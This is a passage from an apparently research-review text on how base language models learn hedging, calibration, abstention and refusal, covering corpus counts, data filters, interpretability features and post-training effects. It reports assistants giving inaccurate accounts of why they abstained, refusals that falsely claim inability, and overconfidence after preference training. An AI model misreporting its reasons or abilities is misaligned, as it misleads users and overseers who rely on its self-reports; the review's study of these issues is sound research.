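| "it should be" | 34.3 | 68.2 |
| "it could be" | 12.3 | 28.3 |
| "it might be" | 10.3 | 33.6 |
| "maybe it's" | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| **All uncertainty phrases** | **222** | **436** |
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| "I'm sure" | 25.1 | 19.5 |
| "it must be" | 7.8 | 14.3 |
| "I'm certain" | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| **All certainty phrases** | **280** | **104** |

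Phrases of uncertainty are about twice as common in answers as in questions, while phrases of certainty are less than half as common in answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that language models imitate this pattern. A model trained on such text would be more likely to produce an answer after "I think it's" and a description of a problem someone wants help with after "I know".

The half of this finding about certainty is less solid. The difference comes entirely from "I know". Without it, the remaining phrases occur about 34 times per million words in questions and 35 in answers, and "it must be" is almost twice as common in answers. "I know" is also an unreliable sign of certainty, since a plain search for it would also pick up "as far as I know" and "how do I know if the file has loaded?". And an asker who writes "I know how to open the file, but I can't edit it" is sure about opening the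 file, but the question is about editing it.

The difference in uncertainty is much more robust. "I think" accounts for about two-thirds of it, but the other four phrases together are still more than twice as common in answers as in questions (134 against 60 per million words). "It should be" is often a correction in an answer, as in "it should be a comma", and dropping it as well leaves 65 per million words in answers and 26 in questions.

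Who hedges matters more for the honesty of base models than how often web text hedges. A hedge helps a reader if it accompanies answers that are likely to be wrong. On Stack Exchange, hedges accompany answers in general, and the people who write answers tend to know more about the subject than the people who ask. A model could learn from this that informed people hedge, and so hedge when it has an answer, whether or not the answer is doubtful. We can't tell from the counts whether the hedged answers on Stack Exchange are wrong more often than the others, because Zhou and colleagues did not compare hedges with the votes or corrections that answers received. That comparison would be the most direct evidence of whether a model could learn calibrated hedging from the site.

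### What people mean by "I'm sure" and "100%"

Zhou and colleagues also read a sample of posts to see how writers used the phrases. In 100 uses of "I'm sure" in questions, they found 34 that admitted ignorance or marked the writer as one of the group, such as "I'm sure it's a simple error". Another 22 ruled something out to isolate the problem. People writing answers often used "I think" to be polite. In 25 cases it softened an instruction or a correction, as in "I think you meant to write...". Dictionaries list "I'm sure" under certainty and "I think" under doubt, but those labels often didn't match how much the writer knew about the problem.

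Zhou and colleagues found a similar result in a second experiment, where they put percentages into the openings, from "I'm 0% sure it's" to "I'm 100% sure it's". They used seven phrasings and 50 questions from each set. After "I'm 90% sure it's", davinci was right on 57% of the TriviaQA questions. Accuracy was usually highest when the stated confidence was between 70% and 90%, and dropped at 100%. For 21 of the 28 combinations of phrasing and question set, the model assigned the right answer a lower probability at 100% than at 90%.

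Zhou and colleagues examined 50 uses of "100%" in questions and 50 in answers, excluding computer code, where it often sets the width of a box on a web page. In 44 of the 100, the writer negated it ("never be 100% accurate"), and half of those were statements of doubt, such as "I'm not 100% sure". Only three of the 100 claimed complete certainty, so an automatic count that treated "100%" as a sign of certainty would have been wrong nearly every time. Counts need to handle negation, but they can't easily separate doubt from politeness.

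### News, books, Reddit and research papers

Stack Exchange is mostly technical and has its own conventions. Ulmer and colleagues compared four other kinds of text: 10,000 news articles, 50,000 Reddit comments, 1,000 papers from the preprint server arXiv and 500 books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old, out-of-copyright works. They counted matches for a long list of epistemic markers, subtracting negated forms and cases where one marker contains another ("almost certain" contains "certain").

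Both the mix of markers and the percentages differed by type of text. News articles contained "100" remarkably often, because reporters quote people who declare themselves completely certain. The number 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in arXiv papers. In the Gutenberg books, 79% of the whole-number percentages never occurred. A model trained on all four could therefore learn to express confidence differently depending on whether the preceding text looks like a newspaper or a research paper, even if its knowledge were the same in both cases.

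Ulmer and colleagues then checked whether the pattern appears in models' writing. They asked six commercial assistants, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, 100 questions from each of a range of academic subjects. They ranked the markers by how often the assistants used them and compared this ranking with those from the corpora. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.33 and 0.53. Ignoring ties, if we pick two markers at random, the one that is more common in the corpus is also more common in the assistants' replies about 67% to 77% of the time. The agreement was weaker for percentages, with tau between 0.06 and 0.47.

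This is modest evidence that corpora shape hedging. The corpora were samples from public collections, and Ulmer and colleagues say they can't be certain whether the text was in the assistants' training data, which the developers have not published. The assistants had also been through post-training, and their instructions invited them to express confidence. A more basic problem is that a model would show some positive correlation whatever English text it had learned from, because "might" is more common than "purportedly" in nearly all English. A model's ranking would show the influence of a particular corpus only if it matched that corpus better than other English text.

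Researchers have not settled on a list of markers either. Zhou and colleagues count "I believe" and "it should be" as weakeners, while Ulmer and colleagues count "I believe", "should", "likely" and "probable" as strengtheners. Someone who applied both lists to the same pages could reach opposite conclusions about the writers' confidence. Rates for single phrases, like those in the table, are safer to compare than totals.

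In the same study, Ulmer and colleagues examined instruction data, which developers of current base models add during midtraining. They took 10,000 examples from each of four open instruction datasets. Strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in all but Tülu 3, though in most of the datasets the largest group was markers that could be read either way. A base model trained on such data has had some exposure to the confident manner of assistants before post-training.

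### "I don't know" and the effect of filters

The theory is mainly about outright admissions of ignorance, rather than hedges. Nobody seems to have published a count of "I don't know", "no idea" or similar phrases in Dolma, or in C4 and FineWeb, two other large open corpora made from web pages. This is surprising, because the corpora are free to download and tools exist for searching text on this scale. A count would give the overall rate of admissions, but it would also have to record what each writer was replying to, because the effect of an admission depends on which question it answers, as the birthday example showed.

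It is also unclear how much of the hedging on the web reaches a model, because developers discard most of the text they collect and no study appears to have measured hedging before and after filtering. Studies of the filters suggest it is only partly true that developers discard forums, where people write "not sure, but maybe try restarting it", and keep encyclopedias.

Some filters are simple rules. C4, an early corpus, kept only lines that end in a punctuation mark, and dropped short ones. This would remove the reply "no idea" without a full stop but keep a paragraph of confident explanation. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested the punctuation rule for their own corpus and rejected it because it removed about 30% of the text. They adopted a rule against pages on which at least two-thirds of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. That rule removed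 under 4% of the text, but it would catch pages such as threads of one-line replies. These effects on short replies are inferred from the wording of the rules, and it is unknown how many admissions of ignorance the rules remove.

Other filters use a model to judge quality. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 grade about 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a small classifier on the grades, and kept only pages that scored at least 3 out of 5, which reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. They then trained a model on each version and measured how well it predicted other kinds of text. The model trained on unfiltered FineWeb was generally better at predicting Reddit, 4chan and Twitter, and the FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers. The educational filter appears to shift a model away from casual conversation and presumably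 from the hedges common there. Academic papers also contain hedges ("these results may indicate"), so the filter may change the style of hedging more than the amount.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted the pages of a 200-billion-token web corpus into 24 formats, such as news article, tutorial and personal blog, and compared the mix before and after applying each of two filters, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext. DCLM-fasttext selects text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Both filters increased the share of question-and-answer forums, which include Stack Exchange. DCLM-fasttext also kept far more comment sections than FineWeb-Edu did.

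These findings are compatible once we separate two kinds of forum. Wettig and colleagues class Reddit as a comment section and Stack Exchange as a question-and-answer forum. An educational filter can favour Stack Exchange, with its polite "I think this should work", and still leave a model worse at predicting Reddit. If this happens, filtering increases the influence of the only source where we know that the people answering questions do most of the hedging.

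We can't tell from the formats which posts survive within each one. Wettig and colleagues trained models on random pages, sampled to match the mix of topics and formats that each filter had produced. This recovered 84% of the filter's improvement in average test scores for FineWeb-Edu but only 35% for DCLM-fasttext, so most of DCLM-fasttext's benefit comes from choosing particular pages within a category. A filter that favours text in the style of GPT-4 might well drop a hesitant forum post and keep a fluent one on the same subject, but this is a guess until someone counts the markers.

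### Chatbot text in the crawl

Since the end of 2022, some of the text on the web has come from ChatGPT and similar assistants. People post the assistants' output, crawlers collect it, and later base models learn from how earlier assistants hedged and refused.

Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a web article on how the company built the corpus of that name, describes an early attempt to measure chatbot text on the web. There is no foolproof way to detect such text, so the developers searched successive snapshots of Common Crawl for seven expressions that ChatGPT often used: "delve", "as a large language model", "it's important to note", "rich tapestry", "intertwined", "certainly!" and "dive into". The frequency of these expressions stayed roughly constant until the snapshot labelled 2023-14, from the spring of 2023, and then rose steeply.

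The timing fits the release of ChatGPT well, and the rise is hard to explain otherwise. But Hugging Face concedes that people also write these phrases and that much chatbot text contains none of them. The list is also a poor guide to honesty. "As a large language model" often introduces a disclaimer or a refusal, but assistants use "certainly!" to agree to a request, and "rich tapestry" has nothing to do with either. Because the developers combined all seven phrases in one measure, we can't tell from the curve how many refusals entered the corpus.

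A much larger and more recent study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), estimated the share of web pages containing text that a language model had written or edited. It sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, ran AI-text detectors on them, and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often they wrongly flagged pages from before 2022. In August 2026, the share was about 24% and growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year in 2023 and 2024.

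| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All | 24% |
| English only | 33% |
| No English | 17% |
| On .com sites | 30% |
| On .edu sites | 6% |
| On .gov sites | 6% |

The correction is imperfect, since the method still gives a share of 1% to 5% for 2019, depending on how well connected the site was, but this error is small compared with the increase.

These figures describe the raw crawl, and the share in a finished training set could be lower or higher. Developers usually combine many years of snapshots, most of them from before the rise. A filter that favours academic writing would probably favour sites with little chatbot text, while DCLM-fasttext might favour sites with more of it, because it selects text that resembles GPT-4's. Visokay and colleagues also count any page that a model has edited, so a hairdresser's welcome message polished by a model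 counts as much as a pasted conversation in which an assistant declines to answer. Nearly four-fifths of the growth came from less connected sites, which largely belong to small businesses, local organisations and private individuals. Much of the new text is therefore probably ordinary prose with few refusals, though a small number of refusals could still matter if nothing else in the corpus resembles them. Researchers have separately tested, on the models themselves, whether these refusals explain why base models refuse requests.

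### What phrase counts leave out

Counting uncertainty markers finds only the ignorance that writers state explicitly. People who are wrong and don't know it write without any marker. A writer who has forgotten the exact year may write "in the early 1980s", an honest way to handle doubt that no list of markers will catch.

Silence is probably a bigger gap, because people who don't know the answer to a forum question mostly read it and move on. Suppose a thousand people see a question about an obscure error message. Ten know the answer, and four of them post it. Of the 990 who don't know, one writes "no idea, but I have the same problem". Admissions of ignorance then make up 20% of the replies, although 99% of the readers didn't know the answer. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is hard to avoid. It affects the theory as well as the counts, because the model copies how often people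 decline to answer among those who chose to write. Questions that nobody could answer often have no replies, so the model has no text to imitate where "I don't know" would have been most apt.

Polite hedges cause the opposite error, because they add to the count but reveal little about what the writer knows. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies showing that people also add hedges when the consequences are serious, and these cause the same error. The social setting also affected how the six assistants expressed uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues asked each one the same 250 trivia questions in roles such as a friend talking to a friend, a suspect under interrogation, and a citizen addressing a monarch. In the neutral setting, most of the assistants gave their confidence in words or in numbers, or not at all. When they addressed the monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both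 forms, although the questions were no harder. Post-training may have contributed to this change, so it doesn't show that base models learn deference from web text.

A count can't establish causes, and Zhou and colleagues present their explanation of davinci's results only as a possibility. The accuracy gap could also arise because "We realize it's" is an awkward way to begin an answer. To decide between these explanations, one could train two copies of a small model, one on the original Stack Exchange text and the other on the same text with the hedges removed from the answers. If weakeners still improved the second model's accuracy, the explanation from the counts would be wrong, at least for Stack Exchange.

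## How well base models track and voice their own uncertainty

Phrase counts show what a base model could have learned about doubt, but researchers have to test the model to find out what it did learn. They look for uncertainty in three places: the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, its internal activations, and its words. These don't always match. Asked for the capital of a small country, a model might spread its probability over four towns and activate a feature that usually accompanies unfamiliar names, but still output "The capital is" followed by one of the four. A reader could then judge how likely the answer is to be right from the model's probabilities, but not from its wording.

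### From letters to meanings

The earliest evidence came from multiple-choice tests. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported that large models were well calibrated on these tests, that calibration improved with size, and that the models could to some extent predict whether their own answers were right. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training made the match noticeably worse. These models are long out of date, and multiple choice is an easy case because the whole answer is one letter.

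Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested free-form answers. They showed a model five example questions with answers, asked a new question, and sampled 50 replies. Another program, usually a second language model, then grouped the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as the same answer. They treated the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the replies as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

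They ran more than 650 such tests on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated. Size made no significant difference to calibration, unlike in the multiple-choice results, where larger models were better calibrated. Models with under a billion parameters got far fewer answers right than the large ones, but they were also correspondingly less confident.

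### Why calibration appears and where it fails

There is already a theoretical reason to expect base models to be calibrated, but it covers only a single threshold on whole texts. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the reasoning from texts to their meanings. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.7 on a large class of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss on the choice between that answer and everything else is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would cut the loss to 0.673. Because such a simple change would improve the model's predictions, training should already have made it.

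To make this precise, let $p_x(z)$ be the probability of reply $z$ to question $x$, let $k^*$ be the most probable meaning, and let $c$ be the total probability of all replies with that meaning. An adjustment scales those replies up or down by an amount that depends only on $c$:

$$\tilde{p}_x(z) \;\propto\; p_x(z)\, e^{\tau(c)\,\mathbb{1}[z \text{ means } k^*]}$$

Here $\tau$ can be any function with values between −1 and 1, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for replies that mean $k^*$ and 0 for the rest. In the example, $\tau(0.7) = -0.44$ turns 0.7 into 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no such adjustment lowers its loss.

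The theorem doesn't show that training reaches this point. To argue that it does, the researchers conjecture that pretraining makes every improvement the network could easily learn, and they support the conjecture by proving weaker statements. Whether an adjustment is easy to learn depends on the question. A model writes token by token, so to make the answer "Paris" less likely, it has to change the probability of the first word of its reply. It can do so only if the network already computes, before it writes anything, how likely its reply is to end up meaning "Paris". The network has to predict its own answer for this, but it doesn't need to know the correct one.

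This gives a prediction that researchers can check without knowing any right answers. Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights, called a LoRA adapter, to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. They trained the adapter to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's final answers to grade-school math problems. The models whose answers the adapter could predict well were also better calibrated.

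The same reasoning predicts where calibration should fail, and tests confirm the prediction in two cases. Base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. Their most common final answer was almost always right, but many of the sampled solutions reached a different answer. A model that needs several steps to reach an answer can't predict that answer at the start. The models were calibrated on the same kinds of problems when they had to answer immediately.

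Calibration also failed after some kinds of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and one further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on people's preferences between replies. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, while DPO does not reward a model for getting frequencies right. Many of the assistants they tested were overconfident. So the pattern in the GPT-4 plots also holds for much newer models and for free-form answers.

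They also expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but they did not test this. The argument implies good calibration only on questions that resemble the training text, and the true answers to TruthfulQA questions are not the ones that people usually write. If most pages that mention a myth repeat it, a model that matches those pages will be confident and wrong.

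The grouping step puts "Paris" and "I think it's Paris" in the same group, so the measure ignores hedging. The explanation also doesn't require writers to have hedged. A model trained on text in which nobody ever expressed doubt should still give an obscure fact a low probability, as long as the text gives it no way to predict that fact. But the theory allows any grouping, including one that separates replies that give an answer from replies that decline. With that grouping, the argument implies that the model copies how often writers decline, whether or not it has the answer.

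### Calibration in the course of pretraining

Some developers release checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight learned from the same text in the same order, so differences in the text can't explain differences between the models.

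On ordinary next-token prediction, models of every size tested had a calibration error below 0.1. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the error fell quickly at the start of training and stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so a model can be well calibrated long before it has learned most of what it eventually will. Model size and training time had a larger effect on both calibration and accuracy when the task was to predict the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage.

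The results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, show that calibration can improve without any gain in knowledge. All the Pythia models did little better than guessing, but the larger ones had lower calibration error because their confidence was lower and varied less. Confidence that varies so little doesn't help a reader tell which answers are right.

A more demanding test is whether a model's confidence changes when its knowledge changes. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, examined checkpoints of two open models, Olmo 3 and Marin. They generated the ten most probable replies to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the probability of the most probable group as the model's confidence. Their main measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than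 a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

They then recomputed the AUC with confidences from an earlier checkpoint, computed without the later model or its answers. They also took the questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another got wrong, and checked which checkpoint had been more confident. The table gives their results for TriviaQA. The last column converts their score into a percentage, counting ties as half and weighting facts gained and facts lost equally. Chance is 50%.

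| Model | AUC | AUC with an earlier checkpoint's confidence | More confident when right, on questions whose outcome changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.88 | 0.83 | 65% |
| Marin 8B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 63% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 68% |

An earlier checkpoint's confidence scores separate a later checkpoint's right and wrong answers almost as well as the later checkpoint's own scores do. Question difficulty therefore also explains most of what looks like a model's awareness of its own knowledge, since common facts are easier than obscure ones for every checkpoint. The last column isolates the part that depends on the model's current knowledge, which is real but modest.

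The questions in that column are all borderline, since the model had the answer at one time and not at another. Wang and colleagues trained an adapter on the same checkpoints to predict whether answers were right, and even it reached only 67% to 69% on TriviaQA. Its advantage was clearer on *Jeopardy!* questions, where it reached 73% to 75%, compared with 66% to 67% for the model's own probabilities. On those questions, the networks contained usable information about their knowledge that their answer probabilities didn't reflect.

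A model that says "I don't know" whenever a question is of a difficult type will decline some questions it could answer and miss gaps in its knowledge of easy subjects.

### Features for known and unknown names

If a network distinguishes what it has learned from what it hasn't, the difference should be visible in its activations. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this difference with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They used autoencoders that others had fitted to the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter base versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

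They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between. For each feature, they took the share of known names on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown names on which it was active. They then looked for features with a large difference, in either direction, in all four categories.

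The best features were in the middle layers and worked across categories. One was active on "Michael Jordan", LeBron James and "12 Angry Men", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", an invented player called Wilson Brown and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men". The features for unknown names were also more active on the titles of 283 songs that came out after the models' training data ended. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

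Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the chat version of Gemma 2 uses these features when it declines to answer. Google had included refusals in its post-training to reduce hallucinations. When they asked 100 questions about unknown names and added the "unknown" feature to the model's activations, the smaller model declined nearly every question. In another test, the same intervention made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" feature led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

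The amount they added was about twice the normal size of the activations, so this test shows that the feature can cause a refusal, not that it usually does. In the reverse experiment, refusals fell sharply when they changed the model's weights so that no part of the network could produce the "unknown" feature, which is better evidence that the feature normally causes refusals. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama.

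So post-training appears to connect an existing signal to a new behaviour, but that signal need not have come from admissions of ignorance in the pretraining text. Ferrando and colleagues found that it affects how the network retrieves facts. When they added the "unknown" feature, later parts of the network that normally extract facts about a name attended less to that name. Distinguishing familiar names from unfamiliar ones would help a network predict text even if no writer had ever admitted ignorance. After a famous player's name, the best prediction of a birthplace is a particular city, while after an unfamiliar name it is a spread over common cities, so a network that can tell the two apart has a lower loss.

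A different feature offers weak evidence that text about missing information matters. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues searched for features that were more active before wrong answers than before right ones. The best of them separated the two with an AUC of 0.73. In a large sample of web text, it was most active on sentences about things that nobody knew or would disclose, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". The same feature thus tends to be active both when other people lack information and when the model is about to answer wrongly. Training on text about ignorance could help a model represent its own ignorance in this way. But this is one feature in a post-trained model, and nobody tested whether it would exist without such sentences in the training text.

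A model can have a signal of its own uncertainty without being able to report it. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, it favoured "Yes" even for names it had no information about. Adding the "unknown" feature shifted the answer towards "No", but without this intervention the feature had not been enough to produce an accurate answer.

Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with pretraining checkpoints, which performed poorly in early experiments when asked to state their confidence, so the researchers left that method out of their study. With an adapter trained on about 5,000 questions, the same checkpoints could give a useful confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. An adapter trained on a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B still worked on the finished checkpoint, with an AUC of 0.87, compared with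 0.89 for an adapter trained on the finished checkpoint. The cues it relied on were therefore present early and persisted, but pretraining did not teach the model to put them into words. Some of those cues may concern the difficulty of the question, as the borrowed confidences suggest.

### Hedges before and after human feedback

Base models do hedge, however. Zhou and colleagues, in their study of how readers react to epistemic markers, also counted the markers that models produce when answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Some prompts asked the models to state their certainty. To find out where overconfident wording begins, they compared three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family: davinci, a base model; text-davinci-002, trained with supervised fine-tuning; and text-davinci-003, also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also compared the base versions of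 Meta's Llama 2 with its chat versions.

The base models produced more weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) than strengtheners (expressions of certainty), and so did the model with supervised fine-tuning only. Training on human feedback reversed the order. To see why, Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. A reward model learns from people's choices to score replies, and developers train assistants to raise that score. The researchers gave the reward model questions about capital cities, with openings such as "I think it's" as the replies. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86.

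The preferences in the reward model's training data were in the same direction but much weaker. Weakeners appeared in 5.0% of rejected replies and 4.5% of chosen ones, while strengtheners appeared in 2.95% of rejected replies and 2.72% of chosen ones. So the people who made these choices slightly favoured replies without markers, which readers take as confident anyway, over replies with either kind of marker.

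This is reasonable evidence that human feedback suppresses hedging, but not every assistant shows the reversal. Of the nine that Zhou and colleagues tested, six used significantly more strengtheners, while the smallest Llama 2 chat model and Claude Instant used more weakeners. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. The later work on calibration shows that preference training still distorts probabilities, but it doesn't count markers, so we can't assume that current base models and assistants differ in the same way.

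The comparison is also weak evidence that base models express their uncertainty honestly. Weakeners outnumber strengtheners in some of the text they learn from, including the answers on Stack Exchange, and a model that inserted both at random in the same proportions would produce the same totals. The comparison doesn't show whether the base models hedged more on the questions they got wrong. Zhou and colleagues did report accuracy for the nine assistants. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and answers with a weakener 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The assistants' wording therefore gave some information about accuracy, but answers marked as certain were still wrong almost half the time.

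### When "Triangular" means "I don't know"

A model can also express doubt by choosing an answer such as "Unknown". In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false, with and without "Unknown" as a third option. In a revised version of the study, they tested recent assistants (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). When "Unknown" was available, the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems, although every problem had a definite answer, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions lowered accuracy by about one point.

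When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the irrelevant word nearly as often, with rates differing by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model's explanation described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When the researchers removed the third option, the models correctly answered 66% of the problems they had abstained on. That score implies that they could solve about 32% of these problems, assuming they guessed at random on the rest. Yet when asked why they had abstained, the models gave answers that attributed it to the problem rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time.

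The results of Ling and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention. The choice of "Triangular" shows that the models don't need a word for ignorance, because they infer from the format what a third option after "True" and "False" must be for, as a person taking the test might. The models also abstained more on problems that took more steps, and they chose "Unknown" on 85% of problems that had no answer. Without the third option, they were less accurate on the problems they had abstained on (66%) than on the whole set (79%). The extra option seems to make the models abstain more readily rather than replace doubt with pure imitation.

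Ling and colleagues attribute most of the effect to instruction tuning. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 at four sizes. The small base models abstained less than their tuned counterparts, but as size increased, the abstention rate rose in base models and fell in tuned ones until there was little difference. They also measured how much the extra option raised the log-probability of "Unknown" at each layer of Olmo 3 7B. In the last eight layers, the average rise was 4.7 in the base model, 13.9 after supervised instruction tuning, and 0.6 in a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Naming any word as an option makes it a more likely reply, so a rise in the base model alone would mean little, but the differences between the versions are large.

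Base models therefore have the habit too. Some of it could come from exam papers and quizzes on the web, where "cannot be determined" is a common last option. In Olmo 3, it could also come from the instruction data that the developers added during midtraining.

### Tracing stated confidence to training text

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the source of models' confidence by searching their training data. They studied assistants built on OLMo, the earlier generations of the Olmo family. They asked each model a question and then asked for the probability that its answer was correct. For each exchange, they retrieved ten training passages that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply.

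They estimated the influence of each passage by comparing gradients, the directions in which training would adjust the network. A passage gets a high score if training on it would change the network in much the same way as training on the exchange. They then paired every passage about the subject with every passage about confidence and counted how often each kind scored higher. They report the result as a ratio, which the table shows as the share of pairs in which the passage about the subject scored higher.

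| Assistant | Passages from pretraining | Passages from post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 43% | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 53% | 63% |
| OLMo-7B | 53% | 55% |

For the largest model, generic talk about confidence had more influence than text about the subject. Xia and colleagues suggest that the model has learned how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. This would fit the gap between internal signals and words, but the evidence is weak. For the two smaller models, text about the subject had more influence, and for pretraining text all three results are close to an even split. The largest model's result also reversed when Xia and colleagues averaged the scores of the ten passages instead of comparing pairs.

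A deeper problem is that the method barely responds to the model's stated confidence. Xia and colleagues repeated the calculation with the stated probability removed from the exchange, and the ratios hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the measure is robust. But if the score is nearly the same with or without the stated confidence, it mostly reflects what influences the model's handling of the question and the prompt, so it can't explain why a model wrote 0.9 rather than 0.6.

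The search also found only passages with matching words, so it would miss a forum post where someone hedges about the same fact in other words. Xia and colleagues did not test a base model, but they compared successive stages of post-training and found that these rarely moved a model from one side of an even split to the other. They suggest, but did not test, that pretraining decides which side a model falls on.

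### What existing models cannot settle

None of these studies varies the pretraining text. The Pythia models were all trained on the same corpus, and checkpoints of one model differ in how much text they were trained on but not in how the writers of that text expressed doubt. Models from different families are trained on different text, but they differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

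The observations also fit more than one explanation of where the uncertainty comes from. Calibrated probabilities and features for unfamiliar names could both develop from ordinary prediction, even in a corpus with no hedging. They could also depend partly on sentences about missing information, as the feature that responds to unsolved fires might suggest. In either case, a base model would give low probabilities to answers it doesn't have, and researchers would find the same features in its middle layers.

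The accounts predict different results for a changed corpus. If every hedge and every "I don't know" were removed before training, the loss argument implies that the model would still be calibrated over meanings but would have no words to express its uncertainty. If calibration got worse, the model must have been learning something about its answers from the hedges, as well as about style. If the number of hedges were instead kept fixed but they were moved to rarely mentioned facts, a model that can connect words to its internal signals should start to hedge on unfamiliar names that were not in the altered text, while a model that had only learned which phrases go with which kind of document would not.

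## Why base models decline requests before any safety training

Base models refuse many harmful requests before any safety training. They sometimes do so by claiming that they are unable to do what the user asked, so their refusals matter for honesty as well as safety. Until 2024, researchers commonly assumed that language models learn to refuse only in post-training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) stated that base models do not refuse harmful requests at all. The assumption was a reasonable mistake, because a base model predicts web text, and few web pages show someone asking for bomb-making instructions and getting a polite refusal.

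### The first measurements

In *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave three base models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They tested Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Meta's LLaMA 1 (7 billion), using greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, while the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

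Checking the opening phrase misses refusals in unusual wording, which Kissane and colleagues expected from base models in particular, though they also read the replies as a check. It also groups "I'm sorry, I won't help with that" and "I'm sorry, I don't know how" together, so the 48% mixes safety refusals with inability refusals.

The prompts differed between models. Qwen's base model could handle its chat version's template, which separates the user's words from the reply. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given its chat template, so the researchers labelled the speakers "user:" and "assistant:" instead. For LLaMA 1, they used only the labels "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:". All three prompts set up a conversation with an assistant. Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates, because small changes to a prompt can greatly alter what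 a base model does.

LLaMA 1 is the most informative of the three because Meta collected its web text before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals tended to be short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long, moralising ones. Some of LLaMA 1's refusals were inability refusals, which were common when the researchers artificially strengthened the model's tendency to refuse, but the post gives no figure for its ordinary output. LLaMA 1 was also a weak model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, so its replies may differ from those of newer models for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

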